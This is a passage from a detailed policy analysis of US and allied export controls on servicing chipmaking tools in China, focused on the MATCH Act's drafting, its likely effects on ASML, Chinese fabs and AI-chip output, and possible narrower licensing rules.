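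SMIC kept making advanced 7-nanometre chips and had an even more advanced process by late 2025. Memory chip production suffered more. CSIS found that American controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese production of NAND flash memory, though it was unsure how long the setback would last. YMTC, the main Chinese producer, had anticipated restrictions. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on replacing American technology.

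The effect of losing engineers on these fabs is hard to separate from other effects, because the same rules cut off new machines and parts, and the US put YMTC on the Entity List that December. No public data compare how often the fabs' machines broke down before and after the engineers left.

The precedent is also milder than a full servicing ban, because ASML's non-American engineers could keep working. In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the company could service even the restricted machines, "but not with U.S. content", and that this restriction affected a limited number of systems.

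His remark raises a question about light sources, many of which come from Cymer in California. If advanced fabs had really gone without American parts since 2022, worn-out lasers should have been causing serious trouble by 2024 or 2025. SMIC's progress suggests that they did not. The company may have had a stockpile, bought parts under BIS licences, obtained them through other companies or used lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier. Under a ban, a stockpile would eventually run out and BIS could stop issuing licences, but Gigaphoton would remain a source unless Japan cooperated.

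### Why etching and cleaning are different

Etching tools probably need maintenance more often than lithography tools do, because reactive gases eat away at the inside of the machine. A servicing ban might therefore disrupt etching sooner. But the disruption would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies make both the parts and competing machines.

One person quoted in SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* said China's copy of a Lam etching tool was poor in 2010, but that by 2023 every component was the same and the spare parts were interchangeable. If that is true of other models, a fab could keep its Lam machines running with parts from the Chinese company that copied them. It could also replace a failed machine with a Chinese one, though engineers would first need to adjust the process and test the results, which can take months. Cleaning tools are generally simpler, and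 Chinese makers are well established in that market too.

China has no such fallback in lithography yet. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company, which Reuters identified as Aishengna, had started to make immersion machines. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Even if all 25 worked as well as ASML's, they would replace only about 7 per cent of the 343. UBS analysts expect China to make immersion tools in high volume in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

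A ban on servicing lithography tools would have several years to take effect before Chinese machines could replace them in large numbers. For many etching and cleaning tools, that period is much shorter or has already passed.

### How many machines do AI chips need?

A large fall in the output of the whole fleet would not necessarily cause an equal fall in AI chips, because these need only a small part of it. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI processor's calculations. A rough calculation shows how many immersion tools that requires:

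- A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. If only a fifth work, it yields 16, so Huawei needs 100,000 wafers.
- At 100 lithography passes per wafer, that makes 10 million passes.
- An immersion tool that manages a third of the theoretical 2.4 million passes a year makes 800,000.
- Huawei therefore needs about 13 machines.

The real number is probably higher, because the same production lines also make phone chips and a fab needs spare capacity. But even ten times Huawei's target would take about 125 machines, just over a third of the fleet. If servicing stopped, Chinese companies could reserve their most accurate machines, best engineers and scarcest parts for AI chips, so that most of the lost production would be older chips. A ban might therefore affect carmakers and appliance companies before it affected Huawei.

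A fab cannot quickly borrow a 50-ton machine from a competitor, because moving one means taking it apart, reinstalling it and recalibrating it without ASML's help. Advanced chips also need the most accurate overlay, which is likely to deteriorate early. A servicing ban would probably do more to stop China from multiplying its production of AI chips than to reduce its current production.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmakers?

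Data on sales, market share and research spending that CSIS analysed in 2024 do not fit well with the argument, often made by critics of export controls, that the controls encourage China to build its own tools. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015, before the main controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021, as they tightened.

The slowdown has at least two possible explanations. The controls of 2022 and 2023 made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign components and advice. Chinese fabs were also buying so much foreign equipment before further controls that they may have needed fewer domestic machines. CSIS says its data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, long China's main lithography company, and so miss much of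 the work on lithography.

China had sought self-sufficiency long before the controls. A national plan called for it in 2006, and a 2015 roadmap set targets of making immersion tools in China before 2025 and EUV tools before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. CNAS concludes that new restrictions would not change this objective.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a government can want domestic tools for years while its fabs keep buying better foreign ones. CSIS itself found that American action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 made officials and companies more determined to replace foreign suppliers. YMTC began its campaign the next year because it feared controls that did not yet exist. A servicing ban would affect machines that fabs had already paid for, so it would probably make them even more determined.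 In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicted that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

Greater demand helps Chinese toolmakers only if a lack of customers is holding them back. That may well have been true in etching, where fabs that had to try Chinese machines gave the makers experience they could not have gained otherwise. In lithography, the main obstacle has been the difficulty of building the machines. CSIS notes that China made some of its greatest industrial progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the US imposed no controls, and argues that technical complexity explains more of the difference in progress between industries than controls do.

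### What data would settle the question?

Analysts could answer much of this question with ASML's service records, which would show how often each component fails, how long a machine runs between service visits and how much of the servicing fabs already do themselves. Comparing parts deliveries with normal consumption would give an estimate of the spare parts Chinese fabs have in stock. ASML treats this information as confidential, but the Dutch government could ask for it when considering licences.

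The most useful evidence would come from machines that have already lost some support, such as those that ASML could not service with American parts. Comparing them with similar machines at unrestricted fabs over the same two or three years would show how much output and overlay accuracy they had lost. It would not show the effect of losing ASML's engineers, who could still visit. To study that, researchers would need to find immersion tools whose owners have maintained them without ASML, perhaps after buying them second-hand, and measure how long the tools stayed accurate enough for multi-patterning.

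## What would the MATCH Act change, and what do its opponents say?

Under current US law, a Dutch engineer can usually take a Dutch part to an advanced Chinese fab and repair a Dutch lithography tool without a US licence. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to stop such visits and, if it did not, would require a US licence for them.

The act began as two similar bills. On 2 April, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 8170, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). On 13 April, Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced S. 4281, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both bills had Democratic cosponsors. The Senate bill defines its terms more fully, so it better shows how the sponsors meant the act to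 work.

### Which tools are covered?

The Senate bill applies two tests to a tool or component. The first is whether it is an "applicable item", meaning anything that is subject to the EAR or that BIS could make subject to them. This includes foreign machines that have any American content or contain a chip that was presumably made with American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking tool would meet this test.

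Under the second test, officials from the Commerce and State Departments must determine that no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) makes the product in sufficient volumes and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Sufficient volumes means enough to meet 75 per cent of current demand from all four countries. Comparable means that advanced chipmakers based elsewhere would have no preference between the two products or would prefer the Chinese one.

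The bill exempts a tool only if Chinese companies can match foreign makers on both quantity and quality. Suppose fabs in the four countries buy 200 cleaning machines of one type a year and Chinese companies can make 160. That is 80 per cent, which is enough to meet the quantity test. But the bill still covers that type of machine if TSMC would choose a Japanese one over a Chinese one. Officials may consider "any other relevant factors", so a good Chinese machine could fail to count as comparable because a chipmaker avoided Chinese suppliers for political reasons.

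The definition also seems to tie coverage to what China could produce on the date of enactment, even though officials must repeat their review every year. On a literal reading, a tool would stay covered even after Chinese makers had caught up.

Whatever the result of the supply test, the minimum list covers every DUV immersion lithography tool, certain etching and deposition tools, and everything that already needs a licence for any buyer in China. It sets no overlay limit for immersion tools, so it would include ASML's NXT:1965i, which the Dutch list leaves out. Chinese immersion tools would fail the 75 per cent test in any case. Chinese companies bought about 90 foreign machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Three-quarters of that is about 67, and China's own maker planned to build about 20 in 2027.

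### Which fabs are covered?

A "covered facility" is any fab that makes advanced chips and has a Chinese owner or operator. The term also includes any facility belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, or a Chinese toolmaker, whatever the facility produces. For example, a Hua Hong plant that makes only chips for washing machines would count.

The definition extends to companies that have a joint venture, a joint development agreement or a similar arrangement with any of these. It has no geographical limit, so a European chipmaker's fab in Germany might be a covered facility if the company had developed a process with Hua Hong, though Congress presumably did not intend that. The servicing clauses apply only to facilities in countries of concern, but the clause on what allies must stop exporting has no such limit.

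The House bill is also broader because it covers any facility that one of the named companies has ever owned or controlled, or that manufactures at its direction. This would make it harder for Huawei to work through fabs it does not formally own.

The bill imposes a "countrywide control" on covered tools, so exporting or servicing one anywhere in China would require a licence, with a policy of refusal. It also restricts the supply of nearly every foreign tool and part to covered fabs, including those that other Chinese fabs could still buy. For example, ASML could keep servicing a simple dry lithography tool at an independent Chinese fab but not at Hua Hong, and it could not service an immersion tool at either.

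### What counts as servicing?

Both April bills define servicing as any servicing of equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote". Their examples include installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software or firmware updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and the transfer of maintenance best practices.

The MATCH Act would close several gaps in current law. A repair would need a licence even if the engineer explained nothing, and so would remote diagnosis, even if all the data flowed out of China. Advice on adjusting a process would also be covered if it concerned equipment at the fab.

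The list does not include hardware upgrades, though fitting a better wafer stage would probably count as installation or customisation. It does include training, but the operative clauses refer to servicing items *in* or *at* a covered facility, so they might not cover a course for SMIC's engineers on a demonstration machine in Taiwan.

The definition also does not depend on who does the work. The House bill requires a US licence for "all servicing" of applicable items in covered facilities, so a SMIC technician who replaced a seal on SMIC's own machine would seem to need one. BIS could not enforce that, so in practice the rule would bind companies with something to lose outside China, especially the toolmakers.

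The Senate bill's equivalent clause has a different weakness. It covers items "also subject to the jurisdiction of the allied supplier country", and Dutch law generally stops applying to a machine once it is in China. A lawyer could argue that a tool sold without a licence in 2021 is no longer subject to Dutch jurisdiction. That reading would exclude many of the machines the clause is meant to cover. The countrywide control would still cover immersion tools, so the argument matters mainly for other equipment.

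### What happens during the 150 days?

The Senate bill gives officials 60 days after enactment to list the covered tools and fabs. American diplomats must immediately start asking allies for matching controls and brief Congress on their progress within 90 days.

By day 150, the Commerce Department must apply the controls to American-made equipment, whatever the allies have done. By then, officials must also certify, for each allied country that makes covered equipment, either that the country has put the required controls in place, or that it has not, that diplomacy has failed, and that further delay would materially harm American security.

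For a country in the second group, Commerce must extend American controls in three ways. It must restrict exports of covered equipment from that country, require licences for servicing at covered fabs and refuse to grant them, and prohibit exports of other applicable items to those fabs.

The bill would give BIS two ways to control the equipment. BIS could declare a Dutch machine subject to the EAR, or restrict what ASML does with essential American components. It might, for example, allow Cymer to supply light sources only if ASML puts none of them into machines for China. The second method doesn't require BIS to claim authority over the whole machine, but it works only as long as ASML needs the component.

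Officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls and the secretaries of defence and energy agree to the extension. If the president signed such a law on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May, or until 29 August with the extension. Commerce could later lift its controls on a country that adopted equivalent controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules.

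A published deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to buy. At the 2024 and 2025 rate, they would acquire about 37 immersion tools in 150 days, if ASML could deliver them and the Dutch government licensed them. Spare parts would be easier to stockpile, and each laser chamber stockpiled in China would weaken a servicing ban. The bill requires officials to report on steps against stockpiling only if they use the waiver.

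The Dutch government may be unable to meet one of these demands in time, because it would probably need a change in EU law before it could require licences for ordinary repair work, and such changes normally take years. The Senate bill accepts other policies "with the same practical effect", so the Dutch government might satisfy the United States by refusing licences for the parts and software that service engineers need, although engineers could still recalibrate machines without them.

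### Does S. 4281 actually require allies to restrict servicing?

The bill describes an ally's obligations in two places, which differ on servicing. American diplomats must ask for countrywide controls on covered equipment and for licences covering both exports to covered fabs and servicing at them. But when officials certify whether the ally has done enough, the condition on covered fabs mentions only exports. The Dutch government might therefore appear to meet that condition if it blocked shipments to SMIC but let ASML's engineers keep working there.

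The gap is narrower than it looks because certification also requires countrywide controls, which the bill defines to include servicing. The Netherlands would therefore still have to restrict servicing of immersion tools throughout China. Servicing of other equipment at a covered fab, such as a dry lithography tool at SMIC, could go unrestricted.

Even that depends on another drafting error. The certification clause refers to countrywide controls on "all" chipmaking equipment, omitting the word "covered", which appears in the request to allies. Read literally, the clause closes the gap, but only because allies would have to stop selling and servicing every kind of chipmaking tool in China, including types that Chinese companies make well. Officials would probably interpret the clause as if it included "covered".

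Officials would also have some choice about which certification to sign. An ally that controlled exports but not servicing would meet the first description, but it would not have adopted everything the diplomats requested, so officials could arguably sign the second. A separate annual report must certify that servicing requires an American or allied licence. This requirement makes the purpose clear but does not specify exactly what an ally must do to avoid American controls.

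The exemption for foreign-owned fabs has a similar fault. The definition of countrywide controls covers exports, reexports, transfers and servicing, but it exempts only "exports" to existing fabs whose owners are based outside the countries of concern. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have large fabs in China. Under this wording, Samsung could apparently receive a new immersion tool there but could not have ASML install it.

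The literal reading is even odder for Dutch machines, because the exemption would not cover shipping them from the Netherlands to China. The exemption is limited to exports, and the bill adopts the existing legal definitions, under which such a shipment is normally a reexport. Elsewhere, though, the bill refers to equipment "exported from the allied supplier country", which suggests that its drafters used "export" loosely. A court or agency would have good reason to treat the exemption as covering both supplying and maintaining these fabs. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "and servicing".

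### How did the bill change after April?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the text of H.R. 8170 with a substitute by Baumgartner and approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Only two of the 22 measures considered that day drew more opposition. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) also records that members adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote. The committee's announcement describes a review of "chokepoint" controls and of advanced fabs in China but does not mention servicing, so it is poor evidence of whether the substitute softened the servicing provisions.

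The changes are much clearer in the version Baumgartner offered for the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). This version may differ from the committee's substitute.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Baumgartner's amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
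| Supply test | China does not make the tool in "high volume" | China cannot meet 75 per cent of demand | "High volume", with officials to decide how to judge it |
| Companies whose facilities count whatever they make | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | The same | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT if already under US restrictions; Chinese toolmakers |
| Exports to covered fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
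| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The June text keeps the definition of servicing word for word but weakens the restrictions on it. It requires a licence for servicing but does not direct officials to refuse one. A later clause makes this less clear by requiring a certification that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied officials treat applications alike.

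It also specifies legal tools that the April bills did not. BIS could remove its regulatory exemptions for allied toolmakers, or "clarify" General Prohibition Ten, the rule against servicing items connected with a violation. Removing the exemptions would be effective for new machines and parts. Clarifying the rule would do little about machines that Chinese fabs bought lawfully, because it applies only where there has been a violation.

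The June amendment fixes neither drafting problem. The certification test still leaves out servicing at covered fabs, and the exemption still refers to exports. But the practical risk to Samsung is smaller because the amendment, like H.R. 8170, excludes existing foreign-owned fabs from its definition of an advanced fab, and because BIS could grant servicing licences under the countrywide control.

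The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defence bill published on 8 December, contains another version. According to Busan Ilbo, it names immersion lithography tools and advanced bonding tools, which join chips in stacks. It gives the Commerce Department 150 days to issue regulations and extends American controls to equipment from allies that do not align their own controls. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. However, its deadline for regulations is 90 days shorter than the one in the June amendment.

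The servicing provisions probably survive in some form. trend's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a report on ASML's reaction, describes the law as a way for Washington to control both the export and the maintenance of European products in China. But Reuters and Busan Ilbo, which give more detail on the terms, do not mention maintenance. trend's one sentence is not enough to tell whether officials would have to refuse servicing licences, as in April, or only require them, as in June.

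The same uncertainty affects the exemption. Busan Ilbo reports that existing foreign-owned fabs are exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls, and expects Samsung and SK Hynix to benefit. This description resembles the earlier wording and does not show that Congress has extended the exemption to servicing.

As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed the new text, though the House could vote that week. The House's 22 July vote was on its own earlier defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on the same day as the House, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that differences remained. Both chambers still had to pass the same text before the president could sign it.

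### Why do its sponsors want it?

The sponsors argue that controls fail if China can get from one ally what another refuses to sell. Baumgartner said he wanted America and its allies to "move in lockstep", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years.

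Mast's claim is too broad. China makes many chips with foreign tools it already owns, and its companies make competitive etching and cleaning equipment. The claim is much closer to the truth for immersion lithography, where Chinese production has barely begun. Baumgartner's description of the act as keeping the world's "most advanced" chipmaking equipment from China is also a little misleading, because China has never been able to buy EUV tools. The act would mainly affect older machines that are still on sale or already installed.

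The sales figures better support the case for alignment, since ASML and Tokyo Electron sold far more to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 than the three big American toolmakers did. The present rules therefore burden American companies more than their foreign competitors, and Chinese fabs still get much of what they need.

The sponsors can also argue that voluntary alignment has been given a fair chance, because more than two years of talks with the Dutch and Japanese produced no general ban on servicing. A deadline would force a decision and give the Dutch government a way to justify to ASML and its own parliament controls it might otherwise reject, though it has shown no sign of wanting one.

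### Does the act violate Dutch sovereignty?

The Dutch government has objected most strongly to the act's reach beyond American borders. It told Politico that this was unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in November (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described a formal rejection that cited sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML.

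Supporters can reply that ASML's machines contain American technology, and that BIS could already require licences for many of them by withdrawing its exemption for Dutch exports. The Senate bill also calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and favours positive incentives, but provides no money for them.

This reply is fairly persuasive for a new machine with a Cymer light source, but much weaker for servicing. If a Dutch engineer uses her own skill to recalibrate a Dutch machine that left Veldhoven in 2021, the only American connection may be a chip inside it. Almost any country important to the electronics supply chain could use the same reasoning to claim authority over foreign labour, and China might well do so.

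The European Commission does not appear to have published a position on the bill. The bill matters to the Commission because the most accurate immersion tools moved to the EU's common control list in 2025. The Commission could respond with the EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. If it added the MATCH Act to the statute's list of those laws, ASML would have to break either European or American law. However, the statute did not stop many European companies from leaving Iran after 2018 to avoid American sanctions, although it forbade them to comply with those sanctions.

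ASML would probably obey Washington too. It makes essential components in California and sells to American chipmakers, so it could hardly do without access to the United States. The act could therefore change the company's behaviour even if the Dutch government never accepted it as legitimate. But Dutch officials would then be less willing to help when Washington next needed them to share information or police exports that American law does not cover.

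### How much revenue would ASML lose?

JPMorgan analysts estimated in November that the act could cut ASML's revenue by 10 per cent from their projection, and its earnings per share by about 12 per cent. In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion tools (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gave a higher figure in October of up to $9 billion in sales at risk. A tenth of ASML's 2025 revenue would be only a little over €3 billion. The two figures probably measure different things. Sales at risk are those the act could affect if officials applied it as strictly as possible, while JPMorgan estimated how far revenue would fall. Both figures predate the December text.

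ASML gave no figure on 9 December. It said the effect on its business and on the industry would depend heavily on coordination between governments and on the guidance for carrying out the law, according to trend. Its shares fell more than 3 per cent that day. The company has an interest in lenient guidance, but its statement is reasonable. The effect on its steady income from machines it has already sold would depend greatly on whether the law only required licences for servicing or also required officials to refuse them.

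Supporters would answer that governments should not let a company's sales decide a question of national security, and that ASML could survive losing a tenth of its revenue. The company would keep its monopoly on EUV tools, for which demand outside China is strong. That argument is weaker for smaller suppliers with fewer other customers. If a servicing ban barely slowed China's production of AI chips, allied companies would lose substantial revenue for little security benefit. There is too little evidence on how quickly unserviced machines would deteriorate to rule this out.

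### How might China retaliate?

China has already made Washington reconsider a chip rule. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for a pause in Chinese controls on rare earths, metals that toolmakers and many other manufacturers need. If Congress passed the defence bill in December, the MATCH Act could become law a few weeks before that suspension ends in January.

China could also easily retaliate against ASML. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A fab with a service contract could demand damages if ASML stopped sending engineers, and Chinese officials could put pressure on the company's local staff and repair centre. ASML would then face penalties in China for complying with another country's export controls.

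The usual reply is that a government that drops controls whenever China threatens to retaliate will soon have none. Joint action by allies would also make it harder for Beijing to punish one country while rewarding another. But the April bills would remove the flexibility that made the last truce possible. BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule because it was only a regulation. The Senate bill would require regulations and allow one short delay, for allies that were making progress. A threat to cut off rare earths would not be grounds for the waiver.

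Some sponsors may see that as an advantage, since it would stop a president from trading the controls for soybean purchases or a tariff cut. It would also leave him with little to offer in a crisis that the controls had helped to cause. The presumption of denial in the June amendment is a compromise of sorts, because officials could overcome it in particular cases without a change in the law.

### Would it help Chinese toolmakers?

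ASML's management argues that the act would speed up its Chinese competitors' progress, and the evidence supports this more for etching and cleaning tools than for lithography. The 75 per cent test partly addresses this objection, because it is meant to spare equipment that China can already make well and focus on equipment that China cannot replace. Banning the first kind would mostly give Chinese companies new customers.

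The act would also restrict Chinese toolmakers. Their facilities would be covered whatever they produce, so allied companies could not sell them components or service the machines they use. Under the June amendment, officials would consider particular parts, including light sources, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing. Restricting components is probably a better way to slow substitution than banning repairs at ordinary fabs, because a Chinese toolmaker that cannot get a precise lens or laser cannot benefit much from extra orders.

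The 75 per cent test is flawed because it measures supply at only one moment. The ban would cover a tool for which China meets 60 per cent of demand, even though the ban itself might enable Chinese toolmakers to reach 90 per cent within two years. Officials would do better to consider how fast Chinese production could grow, but that is harder to estimate and easier to dispute. The June amendment drops the percentage, which gives them more room to consider growth.

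### Would carmakers run short of chips?

The April bills would affect many fabs that make no advanced chips. Every facility of SMIC and Hua Hong would lose foreign servicing for almost all its equipment, and every Chinese-owned fab with an immersion tool would lose servicing for that tool. These companies supply ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, including to some customers in Europe and the United States. If output fell, Chinese officials might give domestic buyers priority.

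The sponsors have a serious reason for covering whole companies. If a rule applied to every SMIC facility, ASML would not have to guess which chips its immersion tools were making or whether wafers were moving between neighbouring buildings.

That reasoning applies much better to immersion tools than to old dry ones. A dry lithography tool in a plant that makes power chips contributes little to AI processors, and its failure could delay production at a car factory. The June amendment reduces the problem by removing Hua Hong and Huawei from the list of companies and by not ordering officials to refuse servicing licences. Officials could then let ASML maintain the older equipment at SMIC while refusing work on the machines that print its most advanced layers.

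## Which narrower rules could close the gaps and leave lawful trade open?

Lawmakers writing a narrow rule on servicing first have to decide which trade to leave alone. There are good reasons to protect four kinds, though each could also hide work that a government would want to stop.

The largest lawful trade is supplying and servicing fabs that make only mature chips. BIS (2024) moved the less advanced immersion tools into a separate entry, explaining that they had "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production" and so did not justify a licence requirement for all of China. The MATCH Act's sponsors disagreed. Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* summarises the first House bill and describes a ban on essential tools for "advanced and legacy chips".

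Foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, pose less risk because their owners also answer to allied governments. The U.S. House's June version of the MATCH Act exempts these fabs only while a foreign company both owns and operates them, so a fab that Samsung sold to a Chinese buyer would lose the exemption.

Safety repairs are harder to define. The lasers in immersion tools contain fluorine, and some deposition and implantation tools use gases that are poisonous or catch fire in air. No government gains from leaving a leak unrepaired, but repairing it may also return the machine to production.

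Finally, some fabs signed and paid for long service contracts before anyone proposed a ban. Exempting all such contracts would leave much of the fleet uncovered for years and reward fabs that signed early because they expected a ban. Allowing a few months to wind the contracts down would be fairer to both sides. In December 2024, BIS similarly gave companies extra time to comply with parts of its new rules.

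Where no one is named below as proposing a rule, the design is original analysis, though others may have suggested something similar.

### Three proposals to cut China off from immersion tools

Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to adopt three measures together. All three depend more on the machine than on who buys it, so they are more difficult to evade but also burden ordinary fabs more.

Under the first proposal, the Commerce Department would classify lithography tools by measurable performance, including wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion, regardless of which chips the buyer said it would make. It would restrict only tools that could make advanced chips after refurbishment. The two authors argue that BIS would no longer have to evaluate each application or prove what a company knew. They are right that BIS would not have to prove knowledge, since a tool's performance does not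 depend on anyone's intentions, but it would still have to evaluate applications unless it refused them all.

They address the objection that China could buy restricted components through other countries and assemble the tools at home. They reply that assembling a lithography tool is much harder than buying one, and that Congress could extend the controls to vital components in later legislation. This reply is reasonable for whole machines but less helpful for upgrades, where a fab already has the machine and needs only a few better parts.

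Deciding where to set the limits is harder, and Fedasiuk and Torres propose no figures. The American control list already sorts lithography tools by the same characteristics. BIS knows that a 1980i can help to make advanced chips, but chose not to restrict it countrywide because it also makes ordinary ones. A different threshold would not resolve the disagreement over whether to restrict such a tool. Modern immersion tools share the same wavelength and nearly the same aperture, and a fab can partly make up for poor overlay by keeping each wafer on one machine. A limit loose enough to exempt the tools most mature fabs use would therefore probably also exempt some that could make 7-nanometre chips.

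The second measure is a countrywide presumption of denial for advanced lithography tools. It would stop unlisted companies from buying tools that SMIC cannot buy, and BIS would not need to find out who was behind a new fab. It would also make it harder for every Chinese chipmaker to buy an immersion tool for 28-nanometre production. Officials could approve such a sale, but the proposal sets no criteria for doing so. The measure would not affect machines already in China.

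Fedasiuk and Torres want the Netherlands and Japan to adopt parallel rules under a binding, public agreement. If diplomacy failed, they say, the United States could, as a last resort, expand its foreign direct product rules to cover allied machines.

The third measure would ban servicing of machines above the performance limits, whoever owned them. Its proponents argue that without it, China could keep its existing machines running indefinitely and undermine the other two measures. The fallback would again be a foreign direct product rule, this time covering American components and software used in servicing. That rule would stop a Dutch engineer from installing an American laser, but not from recalibrating a machine without using American components or software.

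The paper acknowledges that its measures would cost ASML revenue, anger the Dutch government, look like overreach to allies and probably bring Chinese retaliation. It does not estimate any of these effects or discuss carmakers or other customers of mature fabs. Its case for restricting sales and servicing together is sound, because a ban on either alone would leave China with the other, but the measures are narrow only in the machines they cover.

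### Reclassifying a tool after an upgrade

A capability control would be more useful if it continued to apply after delivery. Improving a delivered tool usually has no legal effect until someone resells it. Lawmakers could require a licence to service or supply any tool whose performance had risen past a control limit, as if it were a new machine of that class.

BIS already has a weaker version of this rule. Its list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead, includes a request to service or upgrade an item that someone else altered after export for a more advanced use. A red flag does not itself require a licence, so an exporter that finds an innocent explanation can proceed. Red flags also matter only to companies whose work the EAR cover.

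This rule would close much of the gap on upgrades. An independent firm could still fit a better wafer stage, but the fab would then risk losing ASML's help with the whole machine. The burden on lawful users would be small as long as the rule ignored ordinary variation. Otherwise, a fab might lose its service because a careful technician had improved overlay by a tenth of a nanometre.

A fab could evade the rule by switching to worse settings before ASML's engineers arrived. ASML could make that harder by repeating some of the acceptance tests it ran when it installed the machine and comparing the results. But a fab that no longer needed ASML would have little reason to allow the tests.

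### Making servicing a controlled activity

The MATCH Act would require licences for servicing, including repairs and remote help, even if no controlled item changed hands. Congress would probably need to pass such a law because BIS has only limited power over what people do, as distinct from what they ship.

The EAR already define servicing more narrowly than the act does. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* defines it as inspection, testing, calibration or repair that does not improve an item's basic characteristics, such as its accuracy or productivity. A replacement part must meet a similar test.

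Under BIS's *How to Use License Exception RPL*, a guide for exporters of pumps and valves, whether a part counts as a replacement depends on the performance figures in the control list. A new part that raises a pump's flow from 20 to 22 cubic metres an hour is a replacement if the pump was designed for that range, but one that raises it to 60 is not. Officials could apply the same test to lithography tools, since overlay is one of their control-list figures. Restoring a worn machine to its original overlay would be repair, and improving overlay well beyond that would be an upgrade.

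Under a narrower servicing law, officials could normally allow repairs at mature fabs but review upgrades there under a presumption of denial. At advanced fabs, they could refuse both.

The greatest harm to lawful users would come from delay. If a stopped machine cost €1,000 a minute, which is less than ASML's estimate, a fab that waited 30 days for a licence would lose about €43 million. A mature fab with older machines might lose much less. Officials would therefore have to license a year's routine work in advance, because requiring a separate application for every repair would amount to a ban.

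A Chinese contractor with no business abroad could ignore the law, and a former ASML engineer could give advice by video and leave little evidence. But the rule would still bind the toolmakers, which have software and test data that outsiders lack.

### Conditions that stay with the tool

A licence could also restrict what happens to a tool after delivery. The owner might have to keep it in a named building, leave its overlay above a set limit, use only approved service firms and log repairs. Officials in the United States and the Netherlands can already attach conditions to licences, but they lack a standard set for chipmaking tools and a way to apply it to machines that never needed a licence.

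BIS's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* is a useful precedent. It lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to certain listed fabs that do not make advanced chips. In return, a supplier must:

- notify BIS 45 days before each shipment;
- report the installation of equipment within 30 days;
- tell BIS within one business day if it learns that the fab has begun to make advanced chips;
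- confirm every February that the equipment is not making them, for as long as it services the fab and apparently for at least five years after its last visit.

Nothing sent under the exception may help to run, maintain or repair the more sensitive tools at the same fab, including immersion tools in the 1980i's class.

When BIS created the exception, only one fab qualified. BIS expected to receive 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year from suppliers. About 700 documents a year is manageable, but BIS would need many more people to read the filings if the exception covered 50 fabs. The 45-day notice would also be unworkable when a part fails and the fab needs a replacement the next morning.

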